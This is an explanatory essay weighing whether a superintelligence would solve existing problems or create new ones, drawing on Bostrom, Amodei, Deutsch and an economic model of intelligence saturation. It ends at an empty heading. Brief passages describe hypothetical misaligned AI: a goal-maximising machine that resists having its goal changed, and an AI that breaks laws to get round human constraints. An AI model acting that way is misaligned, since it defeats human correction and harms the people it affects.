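# Would a superintelligence remove existing problems or create new, more complex ones?

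## What does the question mean, and what would count as an answer?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skill. Nobody has built one, though several large AI companies say they are trying. People who take the prospect seriously disagree about what it would do to the world's existing problems. Some expect it to end most of them, including disease and poverty. Others expect the world to settle into a new arrangement with its own conflicts, some of them harder than the old ones.

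### What the words mean

Bostrom's definition excludes AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, because it is superhuman at only one job. It also excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are too loosely joined to count as one intellect. Bostrom points out that you cannot have a conversation with "the scientific community".

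In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use a more demanding definition, which requires a superintelligence to outperform an organisation. For example, it should reliably do better in one year than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts would do in ten, working on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They are less strict than Bostrom about what counts as one system, since millions of copies of a program working in parallel can count as one superintelligence. They stress that physics and the mathematics of computation would still limit it, and that it might be unable to cure ageing or restore the pre-industrial climate.

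The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the idea of superintelligence rests on a mistake, because intelligence is not one quantity that can grow until it becomes omniscience. He argues that any real system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that he doesn't need to assume such a quantity. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass humans. That seems a fair answer to Pinker's objection about a single scale. His point about experiment is separate, and it holds however intelligent the machine is. Time, data, materials and other people's consent may all be limiting factors, meaning inputs other than intelligence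 that determine the pace of progress once intelligence is plentiful.

A problem is a gap between how things are and how someone wants them to be. Whether it exists therefore depends on whose wants count. A rent rise, for example, is a problem for the tenant but good news for the landlord. The gap can also be closed by changing what people want instead of their circumstances. Bostrom lists fine control of human mood and motivation among the technologies a superintelligence could develop. By this definition, a machine that made hungry people content to be hungry would have solved hunger, though hardly anyone would accept that. An answer therefore has to settle which of people's wants count, as well as whose. Bostrom suggested asking the superintelligence to estimate how people would judge an outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time, with better memories and better minds.

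An equilibrium is a state that persists because no participant gains by changing course alone, and it can be bad for everyone in it. If a few people at the front of a seated concert stand up to see better, the row behind has to stand too, and soon the whole hall is standing with the same view as before. Anyone who then sits down alone sees nothing. The concert is also a social dilemma, a situation in which each party's best choice for itself leaves all of them worse off. Many equilibria are harmless, such as everyone driving on the same side of the road.

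An equilibrium is contradictory when its parts work against each other. For example, a fishing village might grow rich on visitors who come for the quiet. Each household earns more by renting out a room, and none could restore the quiet by stopping alone, so the village keeps living off visitors while using up the quiet that attracts them. People worry that superintelligence would create a similar equilibrium, in which abundance depends on people losing their bargaining power. Machines would do the work, which would make goods cheap but also mean that nobody needed to bargain with workers.

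### The two cases

The optimist case is that superintelligence would remove most existing problems and that any new ones would be fewer, milder or solvable. Optimists think that a great deal of misery persists because nobody yet knows how to end it, and that finding out how is what intelligence is for. Bostrom found it hard to think of any problem that a superintelligence could not at least help with. In November 2026 Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that the hopes of AI's proponents include cures for diseases, an answer to climate change and an end to scarcity. Optimists can grant that changes on this scale would cause trouble, because they expect a superintelligence to be far better at dealing with it than anyone has been at solving today's problems.

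The new-equilibrium case is the view that more intelligence replaces present problems with new and more contradictory ones, not with a utopia. People who hold this view can accept that every present problem would be solved. They think that people, firms and governments will change what they do once intelligence is cheap, and that their responses will settle into an equilibrium that nobody may have wanted. Genewein and colleagues do not argue for this view, but they describe a small instance of the mechanism in computer security. As AI becomes cheaper and easier to get, attackers and defenders both have reason to use far more of it. Both sides end up much cleverer and spend much more, and the defenders may be no safer than before.

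So the two camps can agree about everything the technology will do. They part over how everybody else will react.

### What people mean by a "new problem"

Three different things go by this name, and arguments about superintelligence slide between them.

Some "new" problems would be old ones that survive. Suppose that disease and poverty are over. Two sisters still want their mother's house on the lake, and a thousand ambitious students still want to come top of the class. First place is a positional good, which people value because it ranks them above others, so not everyone can have more of it. Quarrels over such goods are ancient, and would look new only because more serious problems had gone. They are a reason to doubt that a superintelligence would leave people with nothing to complain about, but not a reason to refuse one.

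Others are side effects of solutions. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence could stop people ageing. If it did, professors and judges would no longer retire or die on the old schedule, and the young would wait a long time for a vacancy. That is a real cost, but it belongs on the same account as the benefit that brought it, and few people would choose to keep ageing in order to free up professorships. (Ageless dictators are a harder matter.)

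Other problems become possible only with greater power. Bostrom's list of likely inventions includes weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power without the attacker suffering the retaliation that now deters anyone from trying. Another such problem would be a misaligned AI too capable for anyone to stop. Some of these are existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They don't result from solving any one existing problem, so they should be weighed against the benefits of superintelligence as a whole rather than against one benefit at a time.

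Real cases can fit more than one category. Genewein and colleagues mention a recent AI run at OpenAI that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that much of the internet runs on, and drafted repairs. An attacker with the same tool could exploit the flaws before anyone installed the repairs. One could describe this risk as the old problem of break-ins, as a side effect of better maintenance or, if the scale were large enough, as a problem that only this much capability makes possible.

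### Why counting problems settles nothing

Counting problems is a poor way to answer the question, because a count ignores how serious each problem is. A world that replaced five post office queues with one war would have four fewer problems, but it would be worse off. The count also depends on how someone divides them. Poverty can count as one problem or as several hundred million, so whoever draws up the list can make it support either answer.

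To judge a problem, one needs to know how bad it is for the people it affects (its severity), how many people it affects, whether anyone can solve it, and whether they can undo the damage afterwards. The war is worse than the queue on every measure, so that comparison is easy. Often, though, each problem is worse on a different measure. The common cold affects nearly everybody but hardly hurts, while a rare inherited disease may be unbearable for a few hundred families.

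Reversibility deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it affects how much harm a mistake does. Lock-in is an arrangement that has become practically impossible to reverse. Bostrom described a "false utopia", which people might now judge desirable but which has permanently lost things essential to human flourishing. Perhaps nobody living there would be in pain. It might look excellent when judged by the severity of its problems and the number of people affected, and the loss would become apparent only when someone tried to go back. Extinction is the extreme case. If a superintelligence killed everyone, having first solved ninety-nine problems out of a hundred would do little to make up for it.

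Optimists mostly argue that a superintelligence could solve problems we can't, and for one large class of problems they have good reason to. Kidney stones, for example, don't adapt as medicine improves. But when the problem is another party with its own aims, such as a rival army or a competing firm, that party may be getting the same help, so better solvers on both sides may not bring a solution any closer.

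### What the answer depends on

Most disagreements about the outcome trace back to four assumptions, which people often make without mentioning them.

The answer depends partly on whether the system is aligned, meaning that its aims match what its designers or humanity intend. Some optimists suspect that intelligence alone will produce alignment. The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh argues in a newspaper column that people who fear a domineering machine are projecting onto it the habits of a species that evolved under scarcity, and that a very intelligent system might find cruelty self-defeating. Bostrom also warned against reading human motives into machines, but he concluded that a mind without them might be a willing servant, or might want only to make as many paperclips as possible and resist anyone who tried to change its goal. Rafizadeh also supports his view by saying that the most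 intelligent people one meets tend to be among the kindest. He concedes that he is not using "intelligent" in its usual sense, so the observation is a poor guide to machines that companies are building to be intelligent in the usual sense.

The answer also depends on whether there will be one superintelligence or many. Bostrom thought the first might well have no rival. Genewein and colleagues sketch several possibilities, including vast collectives of near-identical copies that share whatever they learn, and large groups of different specialists that organise themselves much as a market does. A single system without rivals would have no equals to get stuck in a social dilemma with, but everything would then depend on one set of aims, and nobody would be in a position to object.

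Any answer also rests on an assumption about whose aims a superintelligence would serve. Bostrom saw a risk that the builders would make it serve only themselves or whoever paid for it. Such a machine could be perfectly aligned with its designers and still be a disaster for everyone else. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, therefore treat the prospect as a problem for governments as well as engineers. Microsoft's AI division favours what it calls "humanist superintelligence", which The News International's *OpenAI Sam Altman predicts AI superintelligence by 2028* (2026) describes as systems that work for people, mostly within particular domains and with limited autonomy. Such systems may well be safer, but it is doubtful whether anything so restricted would still be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

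Finally, the answer may depend on how quickly superintelligence arrives. Problems that people could solve over thirty years, for example by retraining a workforce or negotiating a treaty, may not be soluble in a month. Bostrom allowed that the final step, from a machine roughly as able as a person to a full superintelligence, might take days. Genewein and colleagues think a series of large changes may be a better picture than a single jump, and they note that runaway growth in nature usually flattens out as it meets obstacles.

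Even if each of the four assumptions has only two settings, they give sixteen different futures, and a person can be hopeful about some and worried about others. Bostrom described both the end of disease and the paperclip machine in the same short paper, and concluded that the world should build superintelligence as soon as possible, "with great care". More recently, Common Dreams reported that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, strongly believes a good future is possible, but that getting there probably requires the whole industry to leave its "default path". He is worried because of the assumptions he thinks hold now, though he is optimistic about what could happen under different ones. An answer therefore has to state its assumptions, then compare the problems superintelligence would remove with those it would create, by how bad they are, how many people they affect, and whether anyone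 could solve or reverse them.

### How near it may be

In late 2026, predictions of when superintelligence will arrive range from next year to never. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows its development. In January the same group had forecast superintelligence for 2034, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives even the earlier step, a machine that can take over AI research, a somewhat under 50 per cent chance for 2027. Researchers at large gave later dates in a December 2024 survey of 1,580 of them, which Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) summarises. They gave machines an even chance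 of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but put that date at 2098 when asked about automating every occupation. Common Dreams reports that the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein told her followers superintelligence is not coming.

Much of the November alarm goes back to one document. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the study, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if such acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. However, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the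 most important evidence and that OpenAI found only a small speed-up on a similar measure. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, adds that faster AI research would not show that machines can master fields where data are slow to collect. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, AI reaches an 80% success rate only on real research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. But doubters have often been wrong too. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that expert forecasters and AI researchers had underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies had overestimated it only a little. Outsiders can't rule out superintelligence in 2027, but they can't properly check the claim either.

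## Why do optimists expect a superintelligence to solve most problems?

Optimists mostly argue that a superintelligence would solve problems by speeding up research. Anaesthetics, vaccines and high-yield wheat all came from research, and a machine that could do it much faster should produce more such advances, sooner. Whether that would end most problems depends on how much of the world's suffering persists because people don't know what to do about it.

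### Bostrom's argument

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would, by definition, be a better scientist than any human, and possibly better than all humans combined. Anyone with the hardware could run more copies at almost no extra cost, and it could improve its own code. Progress would therefore speed up in every field at once, and Bostrom thought the machine would quickly develop any technology that people can already foresee. He suggested that it might be the last invention humans ever need to make. In Shah's interview *Nick Bostrom — It's the ultimate invention*, he compared this to handing over a baton, because the AI would do the inventing from then on.

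The most important technology in this argument is mature molecular manufacturing, which means building things molecule by molecule. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence with this technology could eliminate disease, poverty and environmental destruction. He doesn't explain how, but the usual idea is that machines could assemble goods very cheaply from common materials, and tiny medical devices could repair the body from inside. He also expected a superintelligence to be better than people at working out which policies lead to which results. This partly answers the objection that poverty is a political problem, though a government can ignore excellent advice.

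Bostrom attached conditions to his claim that a superintelligence would solve these problems. He said a superintelligence "equipped with advanced nanotechnology" could end disease and poverty, but nobody has yet built molecular manufacturing of the kind he had in mind. If that technology turns out to be much harder to build than he expected, a superintelligence could still help with all these problems, but more slowly.

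The machine would also need a philanthropic top goal that gave everybody a significant share of the benefits. Bostrom wasn't very worried about how to divide them, because he thought even a tiny share would be enough for a very long and very good life. The machine's designers would have to get the goal exactly right, because even a well-meaning team could make a subtle mistake and create an attractive but irreversible state that he called a "false utopia".

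Bostrom thought that a good goal, once in place, would last. Suppose a machine's top goal is to help people. It can foresee that people would get less help if it adopted a different top goal, so it has a reason not to change. He restricted this argument to minds with a definite top goal, and recommended building superintelligence that way. AI companies don't currently do this. They train their systems on vast amounts of text and feedback, then try to find out what sort of goals the systems have ended up with.

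### A century of biology in ten years

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is the most detailed version of the optimist case. Unlike Bostrom, Amodei puts dates on the cures, and his case requires less than a superintelligence. He imagines an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies that each think 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Besides analysing data that biologists had already collected, it would design experiments, direct lab robots or human assistants to run them, and invent new methods.

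He bases his forecast on an estimate that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of all progress in the field. Examples are CRISPR, which lets scientists edit genes, and CAR-T therapy, which reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack a disease. He guesses that powerful AI could raise the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold. A tenfold increase sustained for five to ten years would produce 50 to 100 years of ordinary progress.

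Amodei supports the tenfold figure by pointing out that very few researchers make these discoveries, and that often the same people make several. He infers that success depends on skill, because the credit would be spread more evenly if it were a matter of running experiments until something turned up. The pattern is some evidence for this, but a scientist with one famous discovery also gets more money, better students and newer equipment, which would help anyone make another.

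He also argues that scientists could have made many discoveries years earlier than they did. His example is CRISPR, which occurs naturally in bacteria. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into an editing tool. The example is weaker than it looks, because a cleverer biologist in 1990 would still have lacked the necessary data. In 1987, Japanese researchers reported only an odd repeating pattern in a bacterium's DNA. Biologists worked out that it belonged to an immune system in the mid-2000s, after enough viruses had been sequenced to show that the stretches between the repeats matched viral DNA. Gene editing followed about seven years later.

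Amodei's other reason is that successful projects are often scrappy ones that nobody expected much from, which suggests that ingenuity matters more than money. To be sure of that, we would need to know how many scrappy projects failed, and failed projects are rarely written about. He also mentions the long struggle for support behind mRNA vaccines, but in that case somebody already had the idea and other scientists were slow to back it, so more ideas would not have helped much.

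All this makes it plausible that better thinking would speed up biology a good deal, but it doesn't establish a factor of ten, which Amodei calls a guess. He thinks a factor of 100 may be possible, and is open to a thousand years of progress in five or ten. But he is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, since some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time. He expects clinical trials to delay progress less than people think. Trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. When a treatment works very well, approval comes faster, as with the COVID vaccines, which took nine months.

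From this he concludes that the "compressed 21st century" might bring prevention or treatment for nearly all natural infectious diseases, prevention of Alzheimer's, cures for most mental illness, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He thinks cancer cases and deaths could both fall by 95 per cent or more. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 per cent a year, which he says would eliminate most cancer this century anyway. But a decline of 2 per cent a year cuts the death rate by about 64 per cent over 50 years and 87 per cent over 100. Reaching 95 per cent would take nearly 150 years, so his figure requires more than a faster version of the present trend. His lifespan estimate has a similar weakness. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, but mostly because fewer children died, and Amodei concedes that slowing ageing is a different task.

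Amodei is less confident outside medicine, and his confidence falls as the obstacles depend more on people and less on nature. He notes that developing a cure doesn't by itself eradicate a disease, and that many existing treatments have never reached everyone who needs them. He is less confident that AI can fix poverty than that it can invent technologies, because economies involve corruption, weak institutions and people who distrust treatments that work. He also sees no strong reason to think that AI favours peace or democracy, since it can help their opponents too.

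### What Amodei has said since

Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* sorts the risks of the same technology into AI systems acting against people, misuse by terrorists, misuse by someone trying to seize power, economic disruption, and indirect effects. The indirect effects are the most interesting here because they would follow from success. If the world gets a century of progress in a decade, Amodei expects the resulting problems to arrive just as fast. For example, biologists might learn to make people more intelligent but also make them more unstable or power-hungry. He also reports that AI systems have proved unpredictable and hard to control, and compares training one to growing something rather than building it. That makes Bostrom's condition about goals harder to meet. Even so, he thinks people have good odds of overcoming the risks if they act carefully.

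By June, Amodei had become more worried about how long new drugs take to reach patients. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process, and that without reform, large numbers of AI-designed drugs would overwhelm it. He wants regulators to prepare to accept computer simulations in place of some animal tests, and to set standards now for judging those simulations. He also warns that the economy could get stuck in "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality", in which growth is easy but hard to share.

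Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still held in September that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His 2024 essay gave seven to twelve years on an aggressive timetable, so both forecasts point to 2031–2036. But he now wants AI companies to slow down. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models* quotes him as saying that even an extra year or two, if companies spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. His enthusiasm warrants some caution because he runs a company that sells AI, although calling for slower development does not obviously help him sell it.

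### Problems without end

The physicist David Deutsch reaches a more sweeping conclusion without predicting anything about machines. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that anything the laws of physics permit is achievable with the right knowledge. He reasons that if no amount of knowledge could ever bring about some change, such as curing a particular cancer, that would be a regularity in nature and would have an explanation. The explanation would itself be a law of nature forbidding the change.

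In Horgan's email interview *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, Deutsch defines optimism as the view that all evils are due to a lack of knowledge, and that reason and science can supply that knowledge. He thinks even world peace is possible, because war is an evil like any other and only physical law can prevent people from learning how to end it.

The principle is hard to refute, partly because it has no time limit. A cure that takes a million years to find would satisfy it. It also leaves open who will have the knowledge. Deutsch told Horgan that he worries most about weapons of mass destruction in the hands of people with evil ideologies, and such people would be acquiring knowledge too. A superintelligence could make the principle more useful by finding solutions sooner, but Deutsch doesn't think one is necessary. He argues in his book that humans can already understand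 anything understandable, and that a machine could at most do it faster and with more memory.

Deutsch doesn't expect problems to run out, either. When Horgan asked him to describe his utopia, he replied that he opposes utopianism. He expects deeper theories always to reveal deeper problems, and thinks the world will never be perfect, even after people have eliminated everything they now find problematic. In the book, he describes problems as both soluble and inevitable. He therefore accepts half of the new-equilibrium case, that solving today's problems will leave people with new ones, but he doesn't mind because he thinks people will be able to solve those too. Someone could accept all of this and still worry that a new problem will kill everyone before anybody solves it.

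People who run and fund AI companies tend to make the case more briefly. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in *The Intelligence Age* (2024) that triumphs such as fixing the climate and discovering all of physics would eventually become commonplace. He admits there will be downsides, including for workers. His main evidence is that AI systems get predictably better as companies give them more computing power and data. That is a good reason to expect cleverer machines, but it doesn't show whether fixing the climate depends on cleverer machines or on governments agreeing who pays.

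The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen goes further. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) is largely a list of beliefs, including that more technology can solve any material problem, even those technology caused, and that slowing AI down will cause deaths. If AI is going to cure diseases, some delays must cause deaths, and Amodei would agree. But Andreessen, whose firm invests in technology companies, does not make the benefits depend on the machine's aims or whom it serves, although Bostrom thought everything depended on these.

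### Do people suffer because nobody knows what to do?

Despite their differences, these writers all assume that most suffering persists for lack of knowledge. A rough test for a given problem is whether the richest and best-informed person in the world could escape it. If not, the problem probably persists because no one knows how to solve it.

Alzheimer's disease fits the premise well. A billionaire with the best neurologists can still die of it, and scientists have struggled to work out what causes it. Amodei thinks this is exactly the type of problem that better measuring tools could solve. He thinks prevention might be fairly simple once scientists understand the disease, though reversing existing damage may be very difficult. His own father died of a different disease that became curable just a few years later, so faster research could have saved him.

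Some problems, such as childhood diarrhoea, persist even though we already know how to solve them. Diarrhoea kills mainly by dehydration, and doctors have known since around 1970 that a solution of sugar and salts in clean water prevents most of the deaths. A packet of the sugar and salts costs well under a dollar. Yet the World Health Organization estimated in 2024 that diarrhoea still kills more than 400,000 children under five every year, hardly any of them in rich countries.

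*What drives poor quality of care for child diarrhea?* (Wagner, Mohanan and colleagues, 2024) tested several explanations for why health providers in India often fail to prescribe oral rehydration salts. The researchers sent actors posing as parents of a sick child to more than 2,000 providers. Most providers knew that the salts were the right treatment, but few prescribed them. When the actor expressed a preference for the salts, prescriptions rose by 27 percentage points. The researchers estimated that providers' belief that patients didn't want the salts explained 42 per cent of the failure to prescribe them, while lack of stock explained 6 per cent and financial incentives 5 per cent.

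Deutsch could reply that this is a lack of knowledge, because the providers were wrong about what parents wanted and health ministries didn't know how to correct them. That is fair, and a superintelligence might help even here by working out which advertisement or training scheme would change the providers' minds. But this reply stretches "knowledge" well beyond the kind of research that discovered the salts more than fifty years ago. If the word includes knowing how to get every doctor, parent and minister to do the sensible thing, then nearly any problem is a lack of knowledge, and the premise no longer gives much reason to expect better science to solve it.

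A better reply is that new technology can sometimes remove a difficult human problem. If a vaccine prevents a disease, for example, a village doctor no longer has to prescribe the right treatment for it. Amodei hopes that AI will find more interventions that get around human obstacles in this way, and some surely exist. But somebody still has to deliver the vaccine, and children who haven't been reached with oral rehydration salts may not be among the first to get it.

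The premise is therefore about right for Alzheimer's and the cancers that no treatment can yet control, which cause a great deal of suffering, but it is wrong for many of the diseases that kill poor children. For many problems it is only partly right. Heart disease, for instance, kills some people whom no doctor could have saved and others who never took a cheap pill for their blood pressure.

### What AI has done for medicine so far

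Optimists can point to results as well as predictions, since AI has been used in biology for years. Its best-known success there is AlphaFold, whose creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Working out a single protein's shape in the laboratory could take months or years, and AlphaFold's developers have published predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins. Amodei cites it as proof that AI can beat decades of careful human modelling, though he adds that it is a narrow tool in a narrow domain. A protein's shape can help a chemist design a drug, but researchers still have to test whether the drug works.

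One of the clearest tests of that kind involves rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a phase 2a trial, an early test in patients, with 71 people in China. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out on average 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on a placebo had lost 20 millilitres. This is encouraging because the disease normally only gets worse. But each group had fewer than 20 patients, the trial mainly tested safety, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether the drug helps anyone live longer.

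Results across many drugs are more mixed. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered molecules had succeeded in phase 1, which mainly tests safety. That is well above the industry's usual rate. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug helps patients, about 40 per cent succeeded, roughly the usual rate, though the sample was small. If this pattern holds, AI has been better at designing molecules that the body tolerates than at finding out what causes a disease, which the optimists' case depends on heavily.

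AI may still do better. Trials are slow, so their results describe the AI of several years earlier, and software from around 2020 was far less capable than the systems of 2026. The recent jump in AI's abilities has also had little time to affect patients' health. In June 2026 Amodei was still writing about medical gains mostly in the future tense, and said that nobody knows exactly how AI will speed up biomedical innovation. A drug that entered the approval process in 2026 would, at the usual pace, come out in 2033 or 2034. That is within his window for curing most major diseases, but leaves little time for a second attempt if the first one fails.

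## What does solving a problem take besides intelligence?

A new drug has to spend years in trials and approval, however clever its designer. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei applies a standard idea from economics to such situations. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and if it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots won't help much. He suggests treating intelligence the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He calls this the marginal return to intelligence.

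He thinks how much a superintelligence could speed up progress varies by task, depending on five limiting factors: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, intrinsic complexity, constraints from humans, and the laws of physics. He finds two opposing views equally implausible. One is that a superintelligence would transform the world within days, which ignores how long it takes to build hardware or run an experiment. The other is that data and social obstacles already limit progress so tightly that better-than-human intelligence would add very little.

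### Five limits on intelligence

Cells grow and mice age at much the same rate no matter how intelligent the researcher is. Experiments often have to run in sequence because each one depends on the results of the last. Amodei infers that a project such as curing a cancer may have a minimum duration that intelligence can't reduce. Suppose a treatment needs five rounds of animal experiments, each lasting six months, with a month of thinking before each round. The project takes 35 months. A machine that did all the thinking in a second would still need 30 months, and so would a faster machine.

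In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the writer Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that no AI could come up with working fusion in a day by thinking about every past nuclear experiment. That is surely right, but a day is a very short deadline. A superintelligence that managed it in five years instead of fifty would still transform the world's energy supply.

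A lack of data can also stop brilliant people. Amodei's example is particle physics, where theorists have produced many theories but have too little data from accelerators to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. AlphaFold, by contrast, learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent about fifty years working out and sharing in a public archive. In a field without such an archive, an equally good program could not do the same until researchers built one.

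Some systems are hard to predict even with plenty of data. In a chaotic system, such as three stars pulling on one another, tiny initial differences grow into large ones. Amodei says that even an incredibly powerful AI could generally predict such a system only slightly further ahead than people and computers can today.

In a chaotic system, an initial measurement error ε grows roughly as εe^(λt), where t is time and λ is a rate that depends on the system. A forecast stays useful until the error reaches the largest tolerable size, Δ, at time T = ln(Δ/ε)/λ. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely adds only ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, to T. If errors double every two days, λ is about 0.35 per day, so the better measurement extends the forecast by about 20 days. A further thousandfold improvement would add another 20. Weather is even harder to forecast because errors in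 the smallest movements of air grow fastest.

But people can often manage without a forecast. Nobody needs to know next year's weather to build a roof. Chaos can even help someone steer a system, because a small push at the right moment has a large effect later. In the 1980s NASA engineers used the combined gravity of the Earth, Moon and Sun to send an old satellite to a comet on very little fuel.

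Many solutions also need other people's agreement. Amodei mentions constraints such as the legal requirements for clinical trials, people's habits and the behaviour of governments. He thinks regulation or misplaced fear has greatly reduced the benefits of nuclear power, supersonic flight and lifts. Some constraints are merely inefficient, but others protect people, such as a patient's right to refuse an experimental drug. Amodei points out that an aligned AI would not want to get round these constraints by breaking laws or harming people. A misaligned one might, so the constraints would slow it less.

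The laws of physics are the strictest limit but probably the least important one here. Nothing travels faster than light, some processes can't be reversed ("Pudding does not unstir," as Amodei puts it), and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which limits how densely anyone can pack computation. But no known law of physics prevents us from eliminating malaria or curing Alzheimer's.

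### When more intelligence stops helping

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, offer a way to work out how much a shortage of one input reduces the value of another. One author comes from AI research and the other from economics, and they wanted to explain why their fields disagree about AI's effect on growth. Many AI experts see the price of AI halving every few months and predict explosive growth, while many economists see AI as another useful technology, like electricity, with limited effects.

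Their model, which the Brookings Institution published, divides the economy into two sectors. The intelligence sector covers work that people or machines can do remotely, such as writing software. The physical sector covers work that requires someone or something to be there, which includes surgery and classroom teaching as well as bricklaying. Each sector uses labour and its own kind of capital, and workers can move freely between the two. Total output is

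Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where P is what the physical sector produces, I is what the intelligence sector produces, and τ is a number between 0 and 1 that represents the importance of the physical sector. The crucial number is ρ, which measures how easily one sector's output can replace the other's. If ρ is negative, the two are complements, like a cook and a recipe, and more of one is not much use without more of the other. If ρ is between 0 and 1, they are substitutes.

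Kording and Marinescu assume in their main case that intelligence and physical production are complements. If physical production stays fixed, output therefore approaches a ceiling as intelligence grows, an effect they call intelligence saturation. They also allow for diminishing returns within the intelligence sector, since doubling the computing power behind an AI system usually much less than doubles its performance.

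A simple, purely illustrative case shows how saturation works. If τ is ½ and ρ is −1, the formula becomes Y = 2PI/(P + I). When P and I both equal 1, output is 1. Raising I to 10 while P stays at 1 increases output to 1.82, and no further increase in I can lift it past 2. At that point, extra physical capacity raises output much more than extra intelligence does. Doubling P adds 83 per cent, while raising I from 10 to 100 adds only 9 per cent.

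But the height of the ceiling depends heavily on ρ. The table below keeps P at 1 and τ at ½, so output again starts at 1.

| ρ | Output when I = 10 | Output when I = 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.82 | 1.998 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 2.31 | 3.76 | 4 |
| −0.1 | 2.96 | 17.6 | 1,024 |
| 0.5 | 4.33 | 266 | None |

When ρ is −0.1, intelligence and physical work are still complements, but the ceiling is about a thousand times the starting level. A superintelligence could therefore make a large difference even if the two are complements. To estimate its effect, one would also need to know how strongly they depend on each other, and nobody has been able to measure that for an economy with a superintelligence. Kording and Marinescu take their figure from research on how easily manufacturers can replace workers with machines.

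They have better evidence that the physical sector grows slowly. They note that the price of getting AI to do a given task halves roughly every six months, while the price of the average industrial robot took 30 years to fall from more than $100,000 to about $20,000. American capital input grew by 3.4 per cent a year between 1987 and 2024. If physical capacity grew at that rate and were the only remaining constraint, output would double in about 21 years, only a little faster than Americans are used to.

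The paper's simulations mostly concern wages. In the main case, wages first rise as AI takes over more intelligence tasks, because the extra output outweighs the loss of jobs in that sector, then fall as most workers have to crowd into physical jobs. If the stock of AI capital doubles every six months, wages instead rise throughout automation and then level off. In another scenario, where AI grows more slowly and its products can replace physical ones, wages again rise and then fall, but they can grow without limit once AI does all the intelligence work. Easy substitution therefore helps output but hurts wages while automation is under way. Kording and Marinescu chose many of their numbers only to illustrate the model, so the simulations show what wages depend on, not when they will fall.

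As evidence of saturation, they point out that the number of researchers keeps growing while each contributes less to economic growth. They also cite the psychologist Lewis Terman's long study of children with IQs above 140, who mostly did reasonably well in life but were not all great successes. The study had rejected two future Nobel Prize winners because their IQs were too low. They also say that computers and communications technology never added more than one percentage point a year to growth.

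All this is consistent with saturation, but it is weak evidence about superintelligence. Hiring more researchers of ordinary ability is different from having much more capable ones, and computers in the 1990s did very little of the thinking. Terman's result may reflect the limits of IQ tests more than the value of intelligence. If discoveries are getting harder for people to make, that could even be a reason to want a superintelligence.

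### Why city water is hard

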